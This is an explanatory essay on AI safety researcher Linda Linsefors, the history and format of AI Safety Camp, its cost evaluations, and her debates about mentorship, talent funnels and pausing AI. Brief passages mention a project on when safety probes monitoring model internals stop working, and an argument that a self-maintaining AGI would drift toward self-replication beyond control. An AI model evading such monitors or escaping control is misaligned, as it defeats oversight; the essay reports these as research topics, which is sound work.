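# Linda Linsefors on how the AI safety field should grow

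## Linda Linsefors and AI Safety Camp

Linda Linsefors is a physicist and AI safety researcher. She started AI Safety Camp (AISC), a part-time online programme in which people with a project idea lead small teams of newcomers for about three months. AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing catastrophic harm. It includes technical research on how such systems work and what goals they pursue, as well as law, policy and public campaigning. Much of Linsefors's public writing is about how people enter the field and who decides what they work on.

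Linsefors began studying AI safety in 2017, when newcomers had little besides reading lists and there were hardly any training programmes. She used the reading list from CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, and found it very useful. In a recent comment, she recalled that the standard advice about a decade ago was to gain skills by taking a PhD in machine learning and working on making AI more capable. The reasoning was that so many people already worked on capabilities that one more would make no difference. She now cites this to support her broader suspicion that well-meaning people sometimes do harm because they underestimate their own power.

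On the Effective Altruism Forum, Linsefors introduces herself as an "AI safety student/researcher/organiser" and an effective altruist, a member of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Besides the camp, she ran a four-day workshop in August 2019 at the EA Hotel in Blackpool, a guesthouse that gave researchers free lodging. The workshop was open to beginners, and its announcement, *Two AI Safety events at EA Hotel in August*, gave the main activity as "trying to solve AI Safety". The places filled up, and in *Learning-by-doing AI Safety Research workshop*, Linsefors (2019) promised a second workshop for the autumn. She has also given career advice and maintained a page of links for AI Safety Support, an organisation that grew out of conversations at the camp. Most of the people she advised did not know that they could study the field's best-known introductory course on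 their own for free.

### From a hostel in Gran Canaria to an online programme

The camp began because Linsefors wanted other safety researchers to work with. In November 2017 she went to Effective Altruism Global, a conference in London, to look for a solution that would also help others in her position, which she and her co-organiser Remmelt Ellen called a "multiplayer solution" in their 2018 account. Conversations in the corridors left her with a vague plan to rent a venue and invite people to try research together. Tom McGrath overheard her describing it and joined. She met Ellen while couchsurfing, two more organisers came through a Facebook group, and the core team was complete within a week.

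In their written aims, the organisers said that few experts had time to train or organise aspiring researchers, a problem that has occupied Linsefors since. The camp would therefore have to use expert time sparingly, and it would have no teachers. Participants would propose topics, form teams around the most popular ones, prepare online for about six weeks and then work together in one place for ten days. The organisers wanted people who already thought AI was dangerous but lacked practice, and they did not try to persuade anyone of the danger.

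The organisers planned a small pilot for twelve people in an apartment in April 2018, followed by the full camp in July. But 32 researchers applied, most with good applications, so the organisers booked a whole hostel in Gran Canaria and held the full camp in April instead. They accepted 25 people, and the 21 who could come worked in five teams. The camp cost €11,572, or about €550 per person, excluding some things the organisers paid for themselves. Within a month, one team had funding from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to continue its work, and at least two participants had changed their career plans towards AI safety. The number of career changes was low partly because many of the others were already junior researchers or had made up their minds before they came, which also means the camp was only partly responsible for what they did next.

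In that first spring, senior researchers were slow to answer when the organisers asked them to advise teams. Nobody knew whether to pick people first and build teams around them, or to pick topics first and recruit for them. The organisers tried to do everything at once, and it worked out.

Most of the founders were exhausted afterwards, and some participants took over and organised a second camp in Prague that October. The third took place in a Spanish hotel. The fourth coincided with the arrival of COVID, and the organisers moved it online at short notice. Years later, in the discussion under a fundraiser for AI Safety Camp, Ellen called the third and fourth the weakest editions and attributed this to burnout, the pandemic and very small budgets. The later editions have also been online. Linsefors did not organise all of them, but she was running the camp again, with Ellen, by the time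 it began to grow fast.

### How an edition runs

The camp's year starts in late summer or autumn with a call for research leads, who propose the projects (newer announcements call them project leads). Linsefors, Ellen and Kralisch (2024) put out the call for the tenth edition in August, five months before it started, in *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp (Virtual Edition, 2025)*. Robert Kralisch is an independent alignment researcher who had joined Linsefors and Ellen as an organiser.

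Under the rules for the ninth edition, which ran from January to April 2024, a lead needed some research experience. One year of a PhD, a research internship at a safety organisation, or an earlier programme of this kind was enough, and the organisers were willing to consider other backgrounds. Each applicant wrote a plan using a template, and the organisers commented on it. Anyone who applied on time was guaranteed at least one call with the organisers, and then had until early November to revise the plan. The organisers judged the revised plan and did not count weaknesses in the first draft against the applicant.

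They also looked for a theory of change, an account of how the project's results would reduce the risk from AI. In a discussion under the AI Safety Camp fundraiser, Chris Leong, a former research lead, said the camp was too reluctant to judge which directions are worth pursuing and urged it to require such an account. Linsefors replied that the camp already required one and that this was one of the main criteria. The two may have meant different things. Leong asked for a *strong* case, while Linsefors said that the case had to make sense, which is a lower standard.

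Once the plans were ready, the camp opened applications for team members. *AI Safety Camp 2024*, the call for that edition, told applicants to write with the lead of their favourite project in mind, because the leads, not the organisers, would read the applications. Interviews took up most of December. From January, each team met weekly and every member put in at least five hours a week. One member acted as coordinator, scheduling meetings and checking on tasks, while the lead set the direction and did a share of the work. When the camp had funds, participants who said that money would help could get a stipend, typically $1,000 for a team member and $1,500 for a lead.

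Starting with a lead and a plan settles the question that had troubled the organisers in Gran Canaria, since people now join an existing project. It also means that the leads, who may be only a few years ahead of their teams, give most of the guidance that used to come from outside experts.

The expected workload has since doubled, to ten hours a week for everyone in AI Safety Camp's eleventh edition. That edition ran from 10 January to 27 April 2026 and ended with presentations at an online conference, according to the Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker's listing, *AI Safety Camp 11 (AISC11)*.

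### Growth, and what limits it

*How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp* describes six teams in one of the earlier virtual editions. The 2023 edition had 14 projects and the 2024 edition about 27. The camp grew from 32 participants in its fourth edition to 130 in its ninth, not counting research leads. These participant figures come from a critic's estimate of the camp's cost per new researcher, which Linsefors quoted in her reply. She and Ellen ran the ninth edition unpaid, having frozen the salary money they got from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022.

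In January 2024 Ellen published a post titled "This might be the last AI Safety Camp", but at the end of April Linsefors announced a tenth edition. It ran from January to April 2025 and drew 405 applications for 32 projects, 65% more applications than the year before. The organisers gave these figures in their December 2024 funding case and thought the next edition could reach 40 projects if they raised enough money.

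It did not get that far. While raising funds for the eleventh edition, AI Safety Camp reported that Kralisch had reviewed 31 research proposals and accepted 19, and that Ellen had taken on 10 projects aimed at stopping or pausing AI development. The camp's website listed 27 public projects. *AI Safety Camp 11*, the call for team members, shows that they varied widely. One team would start a YouTube channel about losing control of AI, another would simulate a market in permits for large training runs, and a third would find out when probes, simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of bad behaviour, stop working.

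Demand rose by two thirds in one year, but the number of projects fell slightly the next. Money is part of the reason, and so is the organisers' time. In December 2024 they said that two of them could commit to 25 projects, and that a third organiser would raise that to 35. Someone has to read every proposal and talk its author through the weak points, and that work grows with the number of leads even if the teams later run themselves.

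AI Safety Camp is preparing a twelfth edition. In early 2026 it was raising $126,000 for basic costs, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another grantmaker in the field, was matching donations until the end of March. The organisers planned to start more projects on slowing down AI and to examine the assumptions behind research proposals more rigorously. By November they had set dates for recruiting teams, and cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists applications as opening on the 13th and closing on the 29th of that month. The map gives no dates for the camp itself, but the last three editions recruited in November and started in January, which suggests the twelfth will start in early 2027.

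### Her role now

Linsefors helped organise the tenth edition and then stopped. According to the December 2024 funding case, she would take a break from organising and stay on as an adviser. In the next fundraiser, the camp's organisers wrote that they were "missing someone like Linda, who has moved back to research", and hoped to hire a third organiser if donations allowed. Ellen and Kralisch now coordinate the programme.

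Her recent comments fit that description. On LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the field argues in public, Linsefors has dropped "student" and "organiser" from her profile and calls herself an AI safety researcher. Some of her comments there are technical, including ones on how small neural networks behave when training penalises large errors unusually heavily, and on infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory that extends Bayes' rule to hypotheses that describe only part of the world. She does not seem to have left organising entirely, since her Effective Altruism Forum page lists a March 2025 post announcing a "minimal AI safety unconference", a meeting where the participants create the programme.

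### The programmes and funders around the camp

Linsefors usually explains the camp by contrasting it with MATS, a selective, full-time programme that pairs junior researchers with established mentors. According to cleverhack, MATS runs for 12 weeks in Berkeley and London and pays $1,250 a week. Cleverhack's map describes it as the largest and best-known programme of its type. SPAR is closer to the camp in form. It is part-time and remote, and aspiring researchers work on projects with professionals. It advertised more than 120 of these professionals for spring 2026.

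She often refers to two funders in her arguments. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was the largest private funder of AI safety when most of these debates took place. *Timeline of AI safety* lists a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 among its early grants. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which started in 2017, makes much smaller grants, many of them to independent researchers, and it supported several early editions of the camp.

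### What she argues, and where

Linsefors believes that people well below the level of a MATS mentor can lead useful research, and that a programme that relies on them can take in many more newcomers. She objects to the talent funnel, the idea that a career is a sequence of stages with one programme for each. Real careers don't move through stages in order, she argues, and the funnel makes different kinds of programme look like better and worse versions of the same thing. She wants the field to try many directions, and as an organiser she included campaigns to stop AI development alongside technical research. She also thinks it is unhealthy for AI safety to depend on a single dominant donor.

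Linsefors has not set out her views on how the field should grow in one place. Her posts on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2021 are mostly calls for applications and short proposals. "There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems", from February 2023, is by far the most popular, and its title is its thesis. Her arguments about mentors, funnels and donors appear mainly in comments, many of them from the dispute over the camp's funding around January 2024. She wrote these comments quickly, in reply to particular people, and has withdrawn at least one accusation after hearing more of the facts. In some of them she was also defending a programme that she was running at the time and trying to keep going.

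The camp's documents are weaker evidence of her opinions, because several people wrote them and those people do not always agree. When a donor questioned the projects on stopping AI, Ellen defended them at length under the AI Safety Camp fundraiser and added that Kralisch and Linsefors would have their own thoughts.

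## How to train more people when experienced mentors are few

In early 2021 AI Safety Support asked people interested in the field what was stopping them from working in it and what would help. Linsefors responded to their requests one by one in a post that May. She pointed those who wanted to do research with a more experienced person to the camp and to internships, though she warned that internships were usually very competitive. Commenting on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, a later study of the same data, she recalled that somewhere between 20% and 70% of respondents had asked for things that already existed. A list of links is enough for those people, but not for someone who needs an experienced researcher's time.

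AI Safety Camp tries to manage with fewer mentors, meaning experienced researchers who guide junior ones, whether or not they share a project. Linsefors explained the role of the camp's research leads in the comments under *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (2024), which she wrote with Remmelt Ellen. Research leads may mentor their teams if they like, but their main task is to plan and run a project, which she wrote is much easier than giving general guidance.

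The camp's open call brings in unknown leads, who give their time in exchange for help with their own projects. MATS draws its mentors from a small pool of well-known people and has to make the most of every hour they give. To make up for the leads' inexperience, Linsefors relied on the written plans, which the organisers help to improve, and on the rule that leads work on the project themselves. That rule takes more of the leads' time, but she thought it did much to compensate for their inexperience. She admitted that having inexperienced people lead other inexperienced people was a real problem, and said that solving it was a big part of the camp's work.

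Some evidence supports making leads take part in the work. Linsefors linked to two evaluations that the camp had not commissioned. One included interviews with participants from earlier editions, who got surprisingly little from their mentors unless the mentor put in a lot of hours.

But a lead can't supply everything that a well-known mentor can. According to an unsigned analysis of a MATS alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025, alumni most often credited the programme with better research or technical skills (32 mentions), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from their mentor (21). The survey was voluntary, and successful alumni were more likely to answer. Even so, a reference from an unknown lead is probably worth less to an employer, however well the project went.

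### Does MATS miss anyone worth training?

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, wrote under the same post that MATS had become more prestigious than the camp, so the camp probably did not attract the best people. Linsefors agreed that the camp's average talent was lower and said this was by design. She argued that anyone who thinks only MATS-style programmes are worth running must believe both that only top talent matters and that these programmes never reject anyone worth accepting. She called the second belief "kind of insane". She also suspected that people below the top matter, but was not sure enough to argue the point.

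Linsefors had often selected applicants herself. In *Reflections on applications, rejections and feedback*, Linsefors (2023) distinguished applications with a fixed bar from those with a fixed number of places. When the number of places is fixed, evaluators look for safe choices, and most of the people they reject simply did not stand out. Reading applications more carefully makes more work for everyone without adding places, so she preferred to put the effort into making room for more people. For one event, she accepted the first 20 applicants who met the minimum. For another, she advertised less widely to avoid turning anyone away for lack of space, although this also keeps people out.

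Linsefors first wrote that nobody is good at this kind of selection, then added a note saying the paragraph overstated her view. Joseph Lemien, a commenter who had been reading about hiring, objected that an organisation can work out which traits predict success and measure them. Linsefors accepted this for specific jobs, but she had been thinking of research programmes and grants. Another weakness in her argument is that filling the same number of places with better people can be worth a great deal if people differ enough in what they go on to do.

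The evidence does support her point about perfect selection, though, and some of it comes from MATS. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads the programme, said in January 2024 that it accepted about 15% of applicants. He wrote that many of those it rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers, and that some already had AI safety experience and no better option. MATS has since become more selective. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort, and it made about 120 offers, or one for about 5.5% of applicants.

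Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, cites a case where a senior researcher revisited early ratings of 60 junior researchers. The average rating hardly changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. The two strongest performers had initially been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". Thomas-Walters concludes that selection can distinguish between candidates who differ greatly, but is close to chance near the cutoff.

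MATS does miss people worth training, as its own co-lead more or less says. That gives other programmes a reason to exist, but whether the next dollar should go to one of them depends on how many good people MATS misses, how much a few part-time months in another programme would change their careers, and what MATS would do with the same dollar. A funder worried about the rejected applicants could pay MATS to take more of them.

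Linsefors answered that MATS can't scale. She wrote that after it has taken the top mentors, there are still dozens of people who could mentor and hundreds worth mentoring. If well-known mentors are fully booked, extra money buys few extra places at MATS, and a programme that doesn't need them becomes a better use of the money. Peter Barnett, who took part in the camp in 2021 and found it somewhat useful, reached a similar conclusion from its low cost. He guessed that even someone who puts 80% on the view that only top talent matters and 20% on casting a wider net should think the camp worth running. Neither Linsefors nor Barnett had the numbers their arguments need.

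### The talent funnel

Kidd described his own model of careers in the comments on an evaluation of the camp by the consultancy Arb Research. In this model, people who don't know about the problem first become "informed talent". Some of them then become "empowered talent", who can improve on solutions and attract funding or a job. He argued that informing people takes few resources, but turning them into researchers is slow, because many drop out and much of the skill can be learned only by apprenticing with a small group of mentors. He therefore thought that training and mentorship limited the supply of new researchers more than money did. He also believed that the number of people the field could absorb was limited by how many good research leads it had to scope and lead useful projects.

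The model is meant to help funders. Several people have been through both the camp and MATS, and it is hard to tell how much each programme contributed to their later work. Kidd proposed judging each programme by how well it does its own part, and giving the most money to the stage that most limits the flow of people.

Linsefors replied that this funnel, like every other she had seen, was not exactly wrong but left out so much that it often did more harm than good. One research lead from the previous edition had returned as an ordinary participant in someone else's project. In a funnel that is a step backwards, but she saw it as lending expertise to a project that could use it. The camp also had established academics and software engineers who wanted to try some research alongside their jobs. She also disliked that the funnel made the camp and MATS look interchangeable.

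Defenders of the funnel disagreed about where the camp belonged in it, which helped Linsefors's case. Kidd said the camp and MATS both turned informed people into empowered ones. Sam Holton, the main author of the Arb evaluation, told Kidd he agreed with the model, but then described MATS as the next step after the camp for many participants. The two placements call for different tests, because the programmes compete on cost if they do the same job but need each other if one follows the other.

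She agreed with much of the rest. She said that readers should trust Kidd over her on what MATS participants would otherwise have done, and that MATS's money did more good in the programme than it would as grants to independent researchers. She was less sure of this for researchers living somewhere cheaper than San Francisco or London. She also doubted that mentorship was scarcer than money, but said that if it was, funders should give more to both programmes.

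That only works if money can buy mentorship. For the camp, it nearly can. Linsefors said that a lack of funds had left the camp short of staff, and that with more staff it could do more to help leads improve their projects. It is harder to see how a grant to MATS would produce another famous researcher with time to mentor.

Linsefors offered no replacement for the funnel model and thought any equally clean one would be just as bad. A funder can then do little more than ask former participants what helped, as she wanted Arb to do with people who had done several programmes. The camp itself kept using the funnel in its fundraising. *Funding case AI Safety Camp 11*, posted while she was becoming an adviser, calls the camp "part incubator and part talent funnel".

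### What a new researcher costs

The camp paid Arb $10,000 to do the evaluation. Holton and Misha Yagudin tried to count only people who would not have become AI safety researchers without the camp. They looked up 101 participants from the fourth to sixth camps and found 21 who had published nothing before the camp but had since published on AI or AI safety, not counting their camp project. They then removed those with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, which left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, who had plausibly changed direction.

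They also surveyed participants from every camp. Four of the 24 who replied said the camp had been pivotal in getting them into alignment research, and eight more said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. If the camp was pivotal for none of those who didn't reply, the rate falls to 4 out of 249, or 1.6%. Holton estimated the rate at 5 to 10%, with 70% confidence.

They based the cost on the organisers' proposed budget of $60,000 to $300,000 a year and assumed 100 participants. The last column below applies the same method to the 1.6% rate, a calculation they did not make.

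| Yearly budget | 10% become researchers | 5% become researchers | 1.6% become researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $6,000 each | $12,000 each | $37,500 each |
| $300,000 | $30,000 each | $60,000 each | $187,500 each |

Holton and Yagudin's summary gives a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher, which the camp repeated in its January 2024 appeal. The figure comes from the middle of their range, which pairs a small budget with a low rate or a large budget with a high one. It doesn't include participants' time. A hundred people working five hours a week for twelve weeks put in 6,000 hours, or 600 to 1,200 unpaid hours for each new researcher.

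The 5 to 10% is meant to exclude people who would have entered the field anyway, but the method can only do this roughly. Someone with no research record who applies to an AI safety programme is already interested in AI safety, and might have published within a few years without it. Holton and Yagudin listed this problem themselves. Their filter also errs in the other direction by dropping experienced AI researchers whom the camp may have drawn into safety. The estimate is based on only eight people, so chance alone would allow a true rate of anywhere from about 4 to 15%.

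A bigger problem for Linsefors's argument is that the rate comes from editions held before the camp organised itself around research leads. Jan Kulveit commented that the editions had differed too much in format, leadership and participants to be evaluated together. Holton had more confidence in the fourth to sixth editions because all three were virtual. He hoped to repeat the analysis on the eighth, but no one has done so yet.

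Estimates based on the cost were even less reliable. In the comments, Holton estimated that a million dollars would buy about 333 years of research, at $30,000 per researcher and ten years of work each. Joel Becker pointed out that the model Holton was comparing this with discounts future years by 20% and counts an engineer as a tenth of a scientist. Within half an hour, Holton cut the figure to about 75 and noted that a three-year delay before people entered the field would halve it again.

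Linsefors expected a second report, with interviews of the most successful alumni about how much the camp had mattered to them. Arb does not seem to have published one.

### Kwa's objections and the alumni

Kwa thought there was a more than 30% chance that funders had a good reason for turning the camp down. He cited its weaker talent and its few recent papers. Only two of the papers on its fundraising page dated from 2022 or later, one in a second-tier journal and one at a conference workshop, although the latest edition had 52 participants by his count. He also objected that the camp had commissioned its own evaluation, and that Arb had counted researchers even though a few people produce most of the value. He would have preferred to add up the research that recent alumni went on to do, but he did not have time.

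Linsefors replied that the list covered only work done directly on camp projects, and that most of the camp's value lay in what people learned. She gave the example of Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of the safety organisation Apollo Research, whose later papers were not on the list. Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher at Apollo, noted that the list had only eight papers in all. Six were from the camp's first four years and two from the next two, which is a small drop in the yearly rate, based on very few papers. Output per participant fell more because the camp was also growing.

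On a LessWrong copy of the AI Safety Camp thread, Kwa assessed one camp post that built on his own work. He estimated that it had taken 24 person-weeks and found it slightly weaker than work he had done in nine. A member of the team thought the figure was closer to 12 to 15, and said they had been beginners working about ten hours a week. More recently, AI Safety Camp has reported that its tenth edition led to published papers, follow-up grants and moves into full-time safety work.

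Linsefors accepted that a few people produce much of the value, and said that a lack of very successful alumni would have counted heavily against the camp. But she did not know whether those people would have succeeded anyway. Whether programmes should be more selective because of this concentration depends on how well evaluators can recognise future stars. If they can, they should concentrate on those people. But if they rate a future star as below average, as happened among the 60 junior researchers, a programme that admits more people is more likely to include that person.

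The dispute about independence continued on LessWrong, where one commenter said that people very rarely strongly criticize whoever is paying them in public. Linsefors answered that this was a one-off payment and that the camp was unlikely to hire Arb again. The commenter thought that helped only a little, because people still feel indebted. Linsefors then conceded that outsiders couldn't know that she and Ellen had asked for an honest evaluation.

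Holton had no connection with the camp, but both of Arb's directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, were alumni, and Leech appears in the evaluation as a typical researcher produced by the camp. But Holton and Yagudin also published the $60,000 estimate and the 1.6% rate, which don't help the camp raise money. When Thomas-Walters reviewed 17 talent programmes in 2026, the camp was the only one that had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. None of the 17 had published a comparison with rejected applicants. Kidd replied that better-funded programmes had less reason to commission such assessments, and that Coefficient Giving had studied MATS in detail without publishing the results.

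Hobbhahn and Bushnaq spoke in favor of the camp. Hobbhahn took part in 2021–22, and it influenced his decision to go deeper into AI safety. He rated it below MATS but guessed that it was about 50 times cheaper. Linsefors took him to mean per participant. She estimated that the camp cost $600 to $3,000 per participant and guessed that MATS cost $50,000, which would make the camp 17 to 83 times cheaper. She agreed with him that the camp's projects were of lower quality and its participants more junior.

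Bushnaq took part in the spring 2022 camp and thought there was a good chance that he would never have become a safety researcher without it. His camp project was more or less still going at Apollo, where he believed four of the six people on his team were camp alumni. He had also given the camp €5,000. Established mentors proposed the projects in his year, while research leads proposed the 2024 ones, which he thought were no worse on average after a very brief look. There is little other direct testimony on whether lesser-known leads propose good projects, but Oliver Habryka, who assessed research leads for the LTFF, thought the leads had become markedly worse.

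The testimony of successful alumni can't show how often the camp works. One participant in the previous edition told Linsefors that they regretted joining because they could have learned more elsewhere. It is also easy to credit two programs with the same success. Hobbhahn is one of the camp's best-known alumni, but Kidd quotes him as saying that Apollo would not exist without MATS.

In the end, Kwa still thought that MATS's prestige attracted extremely good people, but he wrote that he might believe Linsefors's explanation of why the camp could do without them.

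### Who is in short supply now

When Linsefors and Kidd argued about this, both assumed that the field needed more researchers. That is less obvious in 2026. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek (2026) gathered published sources on hiring and training in the field, and warned that many were outdated or unreliable. According to Thomas-Walters, Żurek found shortages of senior mentors, experienced operations staff, grantmakers and people who build up the field. Żurek also estimated that research programmes would produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026.

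If this is about right, one more junior researcher is worth less than in 2024, and so is the number Arb calculated. The shortage of mentors that Kidd described two years earlier has continued. Even MATS, the largest programme of its kind, had only about 120 fellows for about 100 mentors in its summer 2026 cohort.

This makes the camp's leads more important than its participants. Each edition gives a few dozen leads practice in proposing a project, planning it and directing others, which is close to the skill that Kidd called scarce. In 2024 he said that several MATS alumni credited the camp with helping them develop as research leads, and that Arb was wrong to leave this out. Linsefors said she was very proud of this and had heard the same from several leads in the previous edition. Holton agreed that it could make a valuable follow-up study. But the 100 participants in Arb's calculation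 do not include research leads, and neither Arb nor the camp seems to have published how many former leads now lead research elsewhere.

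## Trying many directions, including work to stop or slow AI

AI Safety Camp largely lets its research leads decide what to work on. Linsefors defended this in January 2024, in the comments on a fundraising appeal she and Remmelt Ellen had posted. She wrote that she had moved around the field, started more research projects than she finished and changed her mind many times. This had left her very unsure which perspective was right, so she believed in a "lets try everything" approach.

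Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. Linsefors thought there was a significant chance that the solution is something nobody has thought of yet. If so, a programme that only accepts projects from established research agendas will miss it. She added that the only way to explore intellectually is to let people follow their own ideas, without curation from above. She answered the worry that this wastes participants' time on bad projects by saying that participants are adults who can decide for themselves. The camp tells them what to expect, and each project lead has to publish a plan detailed enough to judge the project by.

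The claim about unknown solutions is hard to dispute, but it gives little reason to back any particular project. An edition has about thirty projects, and thirty random picks from all the untried ideas would almost certainly not include a solution. The argument therefore depends on choosing leads whose ideas are much better than random. Linsefors also overstated her case by calling free exploration the only way. Organisers can suggest topics, as she did in 2023, and still let people follow their own ideas.

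Her argument that participants are adults who can decide for themselves is weaker. Newcomers are least able to tell a promising plan from a hopeless one. Even a well-informed volunteer can only agree to spend their own time, so a donor who pays for the organisers has to make a separate judgement. One commenter saw merit both in treating participants as adults and in nudging them towards useful research, and remained undecided.

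### What a project has to show

Linsefors said she accepted any project with a reasonable plan, a theory of change that worked under some reasonable and self-consistent assumptions, and a downside that was not too large. She filtered hard only for the theory of change. Leads had to have thought about AI risk and why their plan could make a difference, and she discussed this with every lead whose project she accepted.

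These tests are a fairly mild form of curation. She asked whether a plan made sense given the lead's assumptions, which she did not have to share. Someone who thinks alignment is impossible and someone who thinks it is nearly solved can both pass, whereas a reviewer who ranked projects by promise would have to decide which of them was right. A project's downside is harder to judge neutrally. Better tools for steering a language model might make it safer or just more useful to its developer, and an organiser needs a view on what makes AI dangerous to weigh that up.

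AI Safety Camp also accepts unfinished plans and offers help with them, which makes it easier for people to pass. Still, Kralisch turned down more than a third of the research proposals for the eleventh edition, though he may have been stricter than Linsefors was.

### How wide the range is

Whether the camp widens the field's range depends on what other programmes offer. For *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Garg collected projects and mentor streams from the public lists of MATS, SPAR, the camp and Pivotal, another research fellowship, and labelled each with research themes. Garg, who had been applying for AI safety research jobs, regards each project as a bet on what the next researchers should work on.

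Themes capture only part of what Linsefors cared about, because two interpretability projects get the same label even if one applies a standard method and the other tries something entirely new. Pochinkov (2023), in *AISC 2024*, summarised the 29 projects open to applicants for the camp's ninth edition. Six were in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a neural network computes from its internal parts, and six were about evaluating or steering models. These two areas, both already popular, made up about two fifths of the list. Another four projects were in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it means for something to pursue goals.

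Some of the other projects were more unusual. Johannes Mayer wanted to work out the algorithms of intelligence and write the whole system as a program, as one would a sorting algorithm, instead of training a network. Jobst Heitzig's team would design agents that meet a target without maximising anything. His example was an AI butler that makes 100 to 150 ml of tea at 70 to 80°C, takes at most ten minutes, spends at most $1 and succeeds at least 95% of the time. In Linsefors's own proposed project, two people would learn to run her online unconference so that she no longer had to.

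### Neglected solutions to crowded problems

Linsefors had already made a more general case for unusual approaches in *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, which she posted in February 2023. Effective altruists often choose what to work on by asking how important, tractable and neglected a problem is. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, measured neglectedness by the number of people or dollars going into the problem. Linsefors proposed counting those going into a particular solution instead. Donors can spend a lot on a problem and still leave one of the best solutions almost unfunded.

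One of her examples was nuclear war. Funders spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on preventing nuclear war and nuclear winter, the long cold and darkness that could follow. Only a small fraction of that money goes into making a nuclear winter less deadly. ALLFED, one of the organisations working on this, researches foods that people can produce without sunlight. With such foods, far fewer people would starve in a nuclear winter, so another dollar for this work might do much more good than you would expect from the total spending on nuclear risk.

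She admitted that her definition is harder to use. There are more solutions than problems, nobody knows how to list them all, and a complete list would include solutions nobody has thought of yet. Neglectedness also no longer fits neatly with importance and tractability.

Linsefors had named preserving rainforests as a neglected response to climate change, but one commenter replied that almost nothing in climate philanthropy is as well funded as natural solutions. Her method makes this kind of mistake easy, because it takes detailed knowledge of a field to see which approaches lack money. A commenter who worked in biotechnology warned that when many people work on a problem and avoid one solution, they may have a good reason. Another pointed out that ALLFED's work becomes less valuable if others make nuclear war less likely, so the total effort on a problem still matters.

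In a reply under the post, the writer, apparently Linsefors again, applied the idea to politics. The writer expected many political interventions to be neglected, even though politics as a whole isn't. This is also a reason for the camp to take on campaigns and lawsuits about AI, even if many people already work on AI policy.

### Two views of alignment, two streams

In January 2024 Linsefors wrote that alignment was probably technically possible, though she wasn't sure, and that even if it was, people needed more time to solve it. She therefore welcomed projects to stop or slow AI, as long as they did not have large adverse side effects. She can hold this position without knowing whether alignment is possible, because if it is impossible, stopping is the only safe course, and if it is possible but difficult, a delay gives researchers time. Slowing down looks bad mainly if alignment is easy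 or if the attempt does harm. She did not say which side effects would be too large.

Ellen believes that AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) cannot be made safe. According to Linsefors, he was therefore only interested in projects that aim to stop AI progress. The two split the camp into streams, and each could accept projects into their own stream independently. Linsefors said they worked very well together despite their different beliefs, and that most of the projects were in her stream.

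Ellen wanted his stream, "Do Not Build Uncontrollable AI", to be open to anyone who thought that the field was not on track to control AGI, that there were fundamental limits to controlling it, or that companies were doing increasing harm as they scaled up their models. After three years of thinking about it, he believed all three, but people did not have to share his conclusion to join.

Four of the 29 projects in *AISC 2024* were in this area. Ellen led one himself, and was looking for lawyers to file takedown requests and prepare a European lawsuit over copyrighted training data, and for programmers to build a tool for creators to check whether a dataset contained their work. Another team planned to find out whether campaigns to message members of Congress have any effect, and might then run one about AI. Brian Penny was building a news site called Luddite Pro. Igor Krawczuk, whose project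 was closer to engineering, wanted developers to specify what a model may be used for and rule out the rest, instead of listing forbidden behaviours one by one.

Ellen's share had grown to about a third by the eleventh edition. Having separate streams protects projects that the other organiser would find pointless, and means nobody has to decide whether a lawsuit or an interpretability project deserves a place more.

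### Projects she wanted to see

In 2023, before the ninth edition, Linsefors published a list of projects she would be excited to see at the camp or elsewhere. She did not claim they were the most important, and said she rarely put much effort into ranking projects in absolute terms because personal fit mattered more. Most of the projects relate to her disagreement with Ellen.

One was to test substrate-needs convergence, an argument associated with Forrest Landry, whose writing Ellen has often shared. Suppose an AI is complex enough to maintain its own components. Its components will vary, and those that help create the conditions for artificial self-replication will tend to persist and spread. Natural selection then pushes the whole system towards replicating itself, even if the AI never adopts replication as a goal. According to the argument, an AGI would have to be complex enough for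 this to happen, so nobody could permanently keep it aligned with any other goal.

Linsefors thought this was a real risk, but she did not know whether it proved alignment impossible or was one more problem to overcome. She thought the answer depended mainly on how well an AI could correct errors. A commenter noted that coding schemes can make copying errors as rare as one likes, and that selection needs variation to work on. Linsefors replied that errors also come from interacting with the environment, and that a small change in an intelligent system's motivation may cause a large change in its behaviour. One of Landry's mentees added that the mathematical guarantee covers a single communication channel, while a physical system has many routes by which signals can leak out and back.

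She compared the problem to cancer. Most human cells have evolved not to defect, and the immune system and medicine deal with many of those that do. If these defences fail, the patient dies but the cancer doesn't spread to other people. A single powerful AI would lack this last protection, so its defences would have to be perfect. Several powerful AIs would compete, and selection would act on them anyway. She agreed that slowing the process enough might amount to solving the problem, and wanted someone to investigate this.

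She also wanted adversarial collaborations, in which people who disagree work through a question together. One possible topic was whether anyone can align superhuman systems. People had already debated this in public, but a camp project would give both sides months instead of an evening. The lead would publish a position, and people who disagreed could apply to join the team. She preferred people with strong reasons for their views, because she thought people without firm convictions would miss important ways of framing the problem.

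Another project was for people who think alignment is impossible, or at least a couple of decades away. If humanity has to settle for less powerful AI, someone needs to work out which capabilities should never be built, and at what level they become dangerous.

The last was a map of what people in the field are ultimately trying to achieve. Classical alignment research aimed at a single aligned superintelligence that would solve all later problems. Linsefors could not tell whether people working on regulation wanted to buy time for that or to keep humans in control permanently, and she suspected that some arguments about alignment came from such differences in aim. She didn't necessarily want everyone to agree. Nobody knows yet what is possible, so she liked that different people were preparing for different outcomes.

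### Who can tell a good project from a bad one

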